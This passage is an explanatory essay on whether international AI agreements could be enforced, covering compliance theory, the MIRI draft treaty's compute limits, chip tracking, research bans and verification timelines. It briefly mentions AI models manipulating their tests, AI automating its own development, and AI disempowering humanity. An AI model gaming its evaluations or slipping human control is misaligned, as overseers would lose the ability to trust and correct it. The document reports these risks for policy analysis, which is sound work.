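# Enforceable international AI agreements, and whether to accept a weak one

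## What makes an agreement between states enforceable?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments to limit or supervise how people develop and use AI systems. A few exist already, most of them broad statements of principle. Since 2025, researchers, officials and AI companies have been debating much stricter limits on the most capable systems, up to a halt on development toward superintelligence, which means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Whether governments would keep such limits is a separate question from whether the limits are wise. Scholars of international relations have studied compliance for decades, mostly with agreements on tariffs, missiles and marine pollution.

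Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list several dangers behind their proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: economic upheaval, AI-assisted biological weapons, police-state surveillance and crises between armed powers. Their main fear is that AI systems will become able to disempower humanity permanently, because nobody knows how to give such systems reliable goals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants a halt, and their paper includes a full draft treaty. They point out that a government could want a halt without sharing the fear of extinction, since a halt would also ease several of the other dangers.

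A country that pauses AI development alone gains little time, by one estimate. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and the gap keeps changing. Some people who want a slowdown would still start with a domestic one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats this as only a first step. It argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to draw on and would slow down too, and that international coordination could follow.

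Most proposals target computing power. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions, which an automated process called training adjusts until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the figures Scher and colleagues use. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write code. An agreement could stop new training but allow inference, so that people could keep using the AI they already had.

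Both activities need specialised AI chips. Governments can find and count these chips because they are physical, expensive (sixteen of Nvidia's H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025), needed by the thousands for frontier training, and produced through a concentrated supply chain. Algorithms are harder to count, and they keep improving. The same amount of compute therefore yields a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive even if everyone complies with it.

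### Treaties and political commitments

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, and obliges the parties to perform it in good faith. A political commitment creates no such legal duty. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This appears to be a political commitment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* gives the US Treasury secretary's account of it. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Two months earlier, the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, as CBS News reported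 in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Even a treaty does not bind states at once. Signing it expresses support, but it gains full legal force through ratification, which often requires a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members, according to the European law journal eucrim. By October 2026 it had one. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, and shows that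 only the European Union has ratified it.

In the meantime, signatories can present themselves as supporters of the first binding AI treaty without having to change their laws yet. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis from Portfolio, attributes this point to the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. However, the Vienna Convention already requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

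Legal form also makes other states react more strongly to an act that would have caused trouble anyway. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by two American lawyers who had served in government, gives the example of the 1972 treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union would have been free to build such defences, and the United States would have responded with its own defence system or another suitable move. Building them in breach of the treaty would have provoked widespread hostility and put cooperation at risk for a long time.

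### Three kinds of weakness

People who call an agreement weak can mean different things, one of which is that it is shallow. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines depth as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can keep a shallow agreement without changing much. On one reading, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was shallow. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, whom Downs and colleagues cite, concluded that it codified cuts that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily.

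People may also call an agreement unenforceable because nobody can tell who is cheating. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, had little of it. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of the violations, according to the political scientist Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite.

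The same treaty was also weak because violators faced no consequences. American officials knew of some Japanese violations and suspected others, but domestic politics kept them from responding. Enforcement is any action that leaves the violator worse off or stops the breach from succeeding, whoever takes it. It doesn't require a court or an international body, so a larger American shipbuilding programme would have counted.

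An agreement can have one of these defects without the others, and fixing one does not fix the rest. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), also of 1972, was shallow because it froze the two superpowers' land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers. Yet each side could check it by national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence). The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind its parties in law. But DataGuidance's *International* (2024) observes that it sets out general obligations and principles without prescribing specific penalties, and Portfolio explains that its conference of parties would be neither a court nor a sanctioning authority.

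### No court above the parties

If a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay and officials can collect the money. No comparable authority exists above states. International law binds them only with their consent, and a tribunal can settle their disputes only if they accept its authority, which they rarely ask it to use. The political scientist Beth Simmons, reviewing theories of compliance in 1998, found that the World Court had decided an average of one contentious case a year during the Cold War. In 1995 it had a record 13 before it.

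An agreement lasts only while each party finds keeping it better than breaking it. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two states does best if it alone races and worst if it alone holds back, but both prefer mutual restraint to an all-out race. If they play once, each gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so both break it. If they play repeatedly, a breach today can bring retaliation later, so restraint may be the better choice. Theorists call the weight of later rounds the shadow of the future. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Two rivals can leave each other's satellites alone because each knows that if it shot one down, it would lose its own.

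The threat of retaliation can enforce an agreement only if the parties care about their future dealings, can see what the other side has done, and will still be able to hit back after a breach. Trade policy usually meets these conditions, since countries that quarrel over tariffs deal with each other again every year. But the threat does little to restrain a government that expects a successful breach to give it a decisive and permanent advantage.

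### Why compliance is high

States seem to keep most of their treaties most of the time. Simmons notes that even some leading realists, who expect governments to follow power and interest, would admit that compliance is fairly widespread. Scholars disagree about why states comply, and the answer directly affects how much enforcement an AI agreement would need.

Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states comply with their agreements in general. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They therefore assume that states tend to comply, for three reasons. Governments lack the time to reweigh every commitment, and their officials follow the rule in force. States negotiate for years, at home as well as abroad, and need not sign agreements that do not suit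 them. Officials also feel bound by law, which would explain why they word agreements so carefully. In a manuscript that Chayes and Chayes cite, the political scientist Robert Keohane surveyed two centuries of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to keep it.

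When states do fall short, the two lawyers look first for causes other than bad faith. One is ambiguity. The 1972 missile-defence treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was unclear whether the treaty allowed this. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the later decision to put a radar near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Another cause is incapacity. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a state that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to change the conduct of power companies and drivers, and may lack the money and expertise to do so. The third is time, since the social and economic changes a treaty calls for can take years.

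They therefore recommend that parties settle disputes over what the agreement means, provide technical and financial help, and make their conduct visible to one another. Governments seldom use military or economic sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

Much of this would apply to AI. Under a cap on training compute, states could disagree in good faith about, for example, whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run. Private companies do much of the work, so a government that signed would, like the state with the power stations, have to build a working system of domestic control before it could comply.

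Downs and colleagues accept the record of compliance but reject what others infer from it. They imagine a school-board member who attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that the orchestras with less practice may have switched to easier music. Similarly, if states avoid treaties that they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and punishment rare, but neither will show what would happen under a more demanding treaty.

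A model of a tariff agreement illustrates why deeper agreements need stronger punishments. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and would both gain from cutting them together, but as the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers chosen for the model, a threat to suspend the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. A threat to suspend it permanently sustains a cut of about 37 percent, and no threat of this type can sustain more. The punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain by cheating, regardless of how much the victim is harmed.

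Historically, stricter agreements have mostly come with stronger enforcement. SALT II, the 1979 successor to SALT I, contained no real enforcement and allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as the rules became stricter. Under the World Trade Organization, retaliation against a proven violation goes ahead unless every member votes to stop it.

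Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule improved transparency, because an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. It also brought an effective sanction, since ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Neither the transparency nor the sanction would probably have done much alone.

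Some deep agreements seem to contradict the theory. The treaties at the end of the Cold War eliminated a class of missiles in Europe and cut strategic nuclear warheads by 40 percent, yet had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so the arms race would not have continued even without the treaties, and the cuts were less deep than they look. That may be right, but this kind of reply could explain away almost any counterexample. A stronger answer is that states can expect punishment even when a treaty does not specify it. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that such expectations helped to sustain some US-Soviet agreements that had no enforcement clauses. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement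 combined.

Chayes and Chayes are probably the better guides to a modest AI agreement, such as a duty to report accidents, since no state would gain much by evading it. A halt on the most advanced AI would be among the deepest commitments states have ever made in peacetime. The good general record of compliance comes from less demanding agreements, so it offers little reassurance about such a treaty.

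### Lasting terms are harder to agree

Enforcement can make deep agreements possible, but states must first agree on the terms. Fearon argues that nearly every international negotiation involves both problems, in that order. States have to bargain first because there are many ways to write an arms or trade treaty, and they rank them differently. They then have to enforce the treaty they choose. Earlier theorists had sorted international problems into two separate groups, those in which states need only settle on a common arrangement and those in which they are tempted to cheat. Fearon's model combines a bargaining phase, in which each side can hold out for better terms, with an enforcement phase, which is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

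The shadow of the future discourages cheating once a deal exists, because a cheat loses more when there are many rounds to come. But before there is a deal, it also gives states more reason to fight over the terms. Suppose that a government loses 5 units to delay by holding out, and wins terms worth 1 extra unit a year. It ends up 2 units worse off if the agreement lasts three years, but 25 units better off if it lasts thirty. The other side can make the same calculation, so both may hold out. Fearon argues that this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory did.

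An AI agreement looks exposed to this problem. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last for decades, and they acknowledge that it would give up the American lead. The initial terms of such a treaty would matter for a very long time, including how many chips each state keeps, who inspects whom, and who sits on the governing council. A government that expected the treaty to hold would have strong reason to contest these terms, while one that expected it to collapse could concede them easily, so quick agreement to a sweeping text may be a bad sign. Delay also has different effects here than in tariff talks, because the technology advances during the negotiations. This puts much more pressure on a government that fears the technology than on one that thinks it is winning.

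### How likely must a breach be to fail?

A small model shows what all this implies for a treaty with a very large prize for cheating. The numbers are an illustration and measure nothing real. Suppose that a state which keeps the agreement gets 0. If it cheats and succeeds, it gains *B*. If the others stop it in time, it loses *L*, which covers the wasted effort and whatever they do to it. Let *p* be the chance that they stop it. Cheating then has an expected value of

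(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*,

and the state does better to comply when this is below zero, which is the case when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

| Gain from a successful breach (*B*) | Loss if stopped (*L*) | Chance of being stopped that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | above 33% |
| 20 | 20 | above 50% |
| 100 | 20 | above 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | above 98% |
| 100 | 200 | above 33% |

With a loss of 20, the other parties must stop one attempt in three to deter cheating for a prize of 10, and five in six for a prize of 100. They could instead raise the loss, as the last row shows. To bring the required chance back to a third, they must be able to inflict a loss twice as large as what the cheat stood to gain. If the prize looks like lasting military and economic dominance, no government can impose a penalty that large short of war.

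Punishment after the event helps even less when the prize is large. Suppose the other states can impose a penalty of 20 on a state whose breach has already succeeded. If the prize is 10, the penalty removes any reason to cheat, however poor the inspectors are. If the prize is 100, the state still gains 80, and the chance of being stopped needed to deter it falls only from 83 to 80 percent. A state with a decisive advantage might also be able to ignore the penalty, in which case it would not deter at all. Trade agreements are typically enforced through slow rulings followed by measured retaliation, which suits small prizes. When the prize is large, enforcement depends almost entirely on stopping the breach before it succeeds.

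The chance *p* is high only if several things all go right. If the other parties would detect 90 percent of breaches and act effectively against 90 percent of those, they would stop 81 percent, which is slightly too few when the prize is 100. They also have to do this within the breakout time, the interval between the start of a breach and the point at which nobody can undo it. Chayes and Chayes, quoted by Downs and colleagues, made the related argument that a high probability of discovery deters a would-be violator by reducing the expected benefits, whether or not sanctions follow. That holds when discovery leads somebody to act. The strategist Fred Iklé raised this difficulty in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?"

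The required chance also depends on the assumption that compliance is worth 0 to the state. If compliance is worth 30, through access to AI services or relief from the race, then with a prize of 100 and a loss of 20 the required chance drops from 83 to 58 percent. If the state expects a rival to cheat and get away with it, compliance might be worth −30. The formula then gives 108 percent, which means that even a certain loss of 20 would not keep the state in the agreement. Verification therefore helps to reassure honest states that their rivals are complying, in addition to catching cheaters.

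### What leaders believe about the prize

The *B* in the model is whatever a country's leaders believe it to be. One leader may believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, while another believes that whoever builds it will lose control of it and everyone will suffer. The second leader would see even a successful breach as a disaster, so the agreement needs hardly any enforcement against that leader's country beyond protection from accidents and disobedient companies.

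Most leaders presumably hold some mixture of these views, and the chance of being stopped that would deter them depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose the prize is still worth 100, being stopped still means a loss of 20, and losing control means a loss of 1,000. A leader who sees a 1 percent chance of losing control values a breach that isn't stopped at 89, and deterring that leader takes at least an 82 percent chance of being stopped. At 5 percent, the value falls to 45 and the required chance to 69 percent. At 10 percent, the value is −10, so the leader has no reason to breach even without a risk of being stopped. These figures are also invented, but they suggest that a modest change in what leaders believe about the danger could do more for an agreement than a large improvement in inspection. This fits the concession by Downs and colleagues about the power of ideas.

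In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Governments have not acted as though they share this concern. The Straits Times reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, presented the Shenzhen understanding as leaving the competition for AI supremacy unchanged and said American laboratories had to keep their lead. A 2026 essay, *An international AI slowdown is ready*, argues that the technical means for a joint US-Chinese slowdown already exist and that political will could appear rapidly once both governments see how much a race endangers them. This forecast about what governments will come to believe is still untested.

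Even a leader who thinks superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe may not hold back if they also think a rival will build it regardless. Restraint then seems to give up the small chance of a good result and prevent nothing. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would go on without him. For people who reason this way, evidence that the others have stopped matters more than further warnings. Governments also differ in how much they fear superintelligence, and their views change with elections and with each new model that turns out to be harmless. An agreement therefore needs enough enforcement to hold the signatory that is least afraid.

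## What exactly would an AI agreement have to limit?

Before governments can enforce a ban on superintelligence, they have to define the acts that would break it. Ideally they would limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Most drafts therefore limit what goes into a model, mainly computing power and sometimes new ideas. The fullest draft, by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, has fifteen articles. They describe its numbers as guesses that need further study.

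### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. The draft sets the limit below the frontier because nobody knows the scale at which training becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Banning only new training runs would let developers keep improving the large models they already have, so the draft also bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. People could go on using these models. Governments could not withdraw many of them anyway, because developers have published their weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

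Developers would need permission to train models using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to submit their code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. An international technical body could then test the finished models and lower the limits if the models were more capable than expected. Without this monitoring, the parties would have to trust that everything below the ban is harmless, and they would learn late if that stopped being true. Some projects, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, could get exemptions even from the ban.

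The draft also limits hardware, because a developer could carry out a banned run on a hidden computer, where nobody can count the FLOP. Any cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility, open to inspectors, within 120 days. Chips in different places count as one cluster if a fast network or a joint task connects them, which makes it harder to split a run among many small sites. A lower limit would be safer, but 16 H100s is already about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, and clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find.

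An inventory of chips is of little use if factories keep making untracked ones. Inspectors would therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could also cap yearly production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which total computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the other side has less and less time to respond. In one worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for 18.9 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the shrinking response time is a good argument for a firm cap on production, which the MIRI draft leaves optional.

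A stricter treaty could require the parties to destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them. Rebuilding them might take a country a decade or more, so others would have far longer to stop a breach. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they want to preserve the benefits of existing AI and think inspectors can keep track of the chips.

### From limits on chips to limits on research

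The limits on clusters and on training depend on each other. In training, an H100 manages about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its theoretical maximum. A developer with 16 of them, the most that anyone may keep unmonitored, would reach the ban after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about four years. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic would double the speed and cut this to two years, which is the figure Scher and colleagues give. Few cheats would wait that long for a model that was already behind the frontier when they started.

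However, algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

| Years of further progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s (16-bit) | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | 8 months |
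| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | under 3 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | 9 days |

About ten weeks after the end of the fourth year, the same capability would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the developer would not even have to report the run. The parties could lower the limit on clusters, but to preserve the original delay they would have to cut it from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so after roughly four years governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

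The limits may already permit more capable models than they originally did. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute in early 2025. If the threefold estimate is right, a developer could have matched it within the limits by about the spring of 2026. MIRI nevertheless kept the original thresholds when it summarised the draft in May 2026.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might hardly need specialised chips.

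The draft agreement would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is prohibited. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling would remain legal.

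The limits on chips would slow this research somewhat even without a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, which would fit easily into an unmonitored cluster. But the rest took more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The threefold estimate comes from years in which researchers could test their ideas at scale, so progress under the treaty would probably be slower. If it were half as fast, it would take four years instead of two before 16 hidden chips could do the job in five months. A treaty without research limits might therefore work for several years, but hardly for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

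### The cost to science

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea. A computer scientist could break the law by publishing a more efficient way to train models, even if it mainly made permitted uses cheaper. Scher thinks penalties could include prison, and expects a ban to cut effort in frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. This estimate is speculative and depends on how credible the threat of punishment is.

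In the United States, such a ban might not survive in court. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment it exists, even when private citizens produce it. Courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Training methods would be harder to keep secret than bomb designs, because far more people work on them and they have many more peaceful uses.

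Researchers would also have trouble knowing which work was allowed, because the technical body could change what was prohibited as the field changed. The draft's definition of AI may be too broad, as its authors admit, and would need refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers. Enforcement would mean monitoring people who had done nothing wrong. The draft suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms adds lie detectors and sting operations, with the warning that some mechanisms may turn out to be undesirable.

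The world would also give up the benefits of better AI, and companies and investors would lose money. Scher and colleagues accept these losses. They answer the concern about freedom by arguing that the present course is worse, since superintelligence could end up under the control of perhaps one to ten people. That will persuade people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but those who think it is remote will see a definite loss of freedom in return for protection from an unlikely danger.

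A narrower ban could cover only methods for training across scattered small clusters, which directly undermine inspection. It would leave most computer science research unrestricted. But the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling, so the narrower ban would suit only a short treaty.

### Models that can do the research themselves

The draft restricts human researchers but lets people run existing AI models. It bases this on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance the creation of superintelligence. It adds that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control inference as well as training.

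That point has probably arrived, at least inside one leading company. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses AI risks, concluded that a report by the AI company Anthropic did not adequately support the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, but that AI could not yet develop its own successor without people.

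Stronger evidence came in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

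Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. People judge their own productivity badly, so this estimate is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. Outsiders also cannot properly check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

Anthropic's models had plenty of chips for experiments. Under the draft, a company could ask its models for ideas but could not test those ideas in large training runs, and researchers disagree about how much that would hold it back. Still, the threefold estimate describes a time when people did nearly all the work. If AI doubled that pace, then after only one year, 16 hidden chips could do the job in five months.

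An agreement signed now would therefore have to limit some uses of AI as well. Those limits would have to start inside the companies, because Anthropic's acceleration comes from unreleased models, which rules for public services would miss. Scher's catalogue of mechanisms includes monitoring models' activity for signs of prohibited research. Many AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons. AI research would be harder to detect because much of it looks like ordinary programming. The monitoring could also expose private conversations and trade secrets.

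Another option is to restrict chips so that they run only approved models, and to leave the models that are best at AI research off the approved list. Inspectors would then have less need to read anyone's conversations. But those models are probably also the most useful to programmers and scientists, so people would lose tools they already rely on. This option would also require reliable controls on the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals generally depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

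Governments could also forbid companies to train or release models that are good at AI research. The ban has to come before such a model is released, because anyone can copy a published model, and small ones run on home computers. Scher sees one advantage in the shift from human to automated research, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring scientists.

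Existing models could become more capable even under a perfect ban on training. Many models solve harder problems when they spend more computation on each answer or receive better instructions. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither counts as training under the draft. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but by their own test it now needs limits on use that it does not contain.

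### Narrower designs

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), did cover use. It proposed that states prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. A ban on possession was more practical when fewer such models existed. By mid-2025 it would have applied to at least 50, many of them free to download. The draft relied on yearly conferences to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, so it did not ban research, and it left the creation of an inspection agency to later talks.

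*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other authors' proposals to start regulation at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, but does not choose a number. Under its conditional treaty, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would set the threshold. Developers above it would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make sure development paused.

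The conditional treaty lets training go ahead unless somebody finds a problem, whereas the MIRI draft stops it unless somebody grants an exemption. That makes the conditional treaty much easier for a government to accept. Auditors could also test directly whether a model can do AI research, which a count of FLOP cannot show. But the treaty would work only as well as the tests, and Britain's own institute has said these tests cannot certify a system as safe. Each government would also have to halt its own companies, perhaps just as they were pulling ahead.

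A still weaker agreement would require only advance notice of large training runs, which MIRI suggests as an early step towards the full agreement. The two governments would tell each other about major runs before they began, but neither would have to cancel one. This could prevent some false alarms, but it could also lead a government to speed up if it learned that it was falling behind. Advance notice would also reveal less about AI progress than it once would have. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, so a list of its large runs would have given little sign of the change.

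Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants the United States and China to agree in advance on warning signs that would lead them to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development. Examples include rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own and more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. The two countries would act when the signs showed that danger was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Wagman, who once led Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks they can do this without sharing values, because neither gains from losing control of its AI.

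It is hard to turn a warning sign into a number that both sides can measure. Anthropic has tried to do this in its own safety policy, which sets a threshold at which AI has made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said that it had not reached this threshold. In its filing to sell shares to the public, it said that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, concluded from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had probably crossed the threshold already. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so the company may or may not have crossed it. This uncertainty remained even though Anthropic willingly gave outsiders 11 weeks of unusual access. Rival governments would have less access and more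 reason to dispute the result.

| Design | What states must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Ban large training runs, register chips, restrict research | Research by existing models |
| Compute cap (Miotti) | Ban the largest models, including their use | Inspection agency, better algorithms between reviews |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Audit large models and pause risky ones | The threshold, and what counts as unacceptable risk |
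| Advance notice (MIRI) | Announce large training runs | Any limit on those runs |
| Warning signs and brakes (Wagman) | Slow down when agreed signs appear | How to measure the signs |

Of the narrower designs, the conditional treaty and Wagman's brakes look best suited to AI that does research, because both respond to what AI can do. But their rules are vaguer than a definite threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, and governments could argue for months about whether a risk is unacceptable.

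### Do the exact terms have to come first?

Some supporters of a treaty think it is too early to focus on thresholds. In their view, countries that clearly share a goal can start negotiating before they know the rules, and will end up with strong ones. Trade negotiators begin by agreeing that they want more trade, and only later find out which industries each side insists on protecting. The nuclear powers wanted to avoid nuclear war and worked towards that through a series of treaties, from the partial test ban of 1963 to New START in 2010. By contrast, governments never agreed on the purpose of the pandemic agreement they proposed in 2021, and the result contains few firm commitments.

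The nuclear record also shows that a shared goal isn't enough to produce an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union made a counterproposal with the same declared aim. They could not agree on how to achieve it, and more than twenty years passed before a treaty limited the spread of the weapons. The world survived the delay partly because few countries could build the bomb quickly, but AI developers are moving much faster.

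Governments also probably don't share the goal, since the United States still wants to keep its lead. Even people who agree that nobody should build unsafe superintelligence can mean very different things by it. Scher and colleagues would halt development, while Scholefield and colleagues would let it continue as long as auditors were satisfied.

The argument is right that the numbers can be settled later. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons left the details of inspection to later agreements with each country, and the MIRI draft puts many of its own details into annexes. AI thresholds will have to change anyway. The procedure for changing them is harder to postpone. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If they deadlock,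 the old limit remains and allows more capable models every year. The parties could instead include a schedule that cuts the limit to a third of its level each year unless both countries vote to stop it. The same initial limit would then produce a lasting halt rather than a temporary one. Governments would therefore need to settle the procedure, and whether the agreement covers use as well as training, before they signed.

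## How would cheating be detected in time?

To stop a breach, the other parties have to notice it, agree on what they have seen and act, all before the breakout time runs out:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

Delays at each step add up, so an early satellite picture is little use if diplomats then argue over it for a month. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a system finds a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model, it informs governments too late to serve as a warning.

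### How far a hidden cluster could get

The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the draft's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours. The process can therefore take up to six days, plus the council's deliberations, which the draft doesn't limit. A party with credible information could probably skip the five days by going straight to the council. This is fast by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, allows ten days for the answer alone.

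Suppose that a state has 10,000 H100s in a hidden building. Each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they reach the draft's ban after

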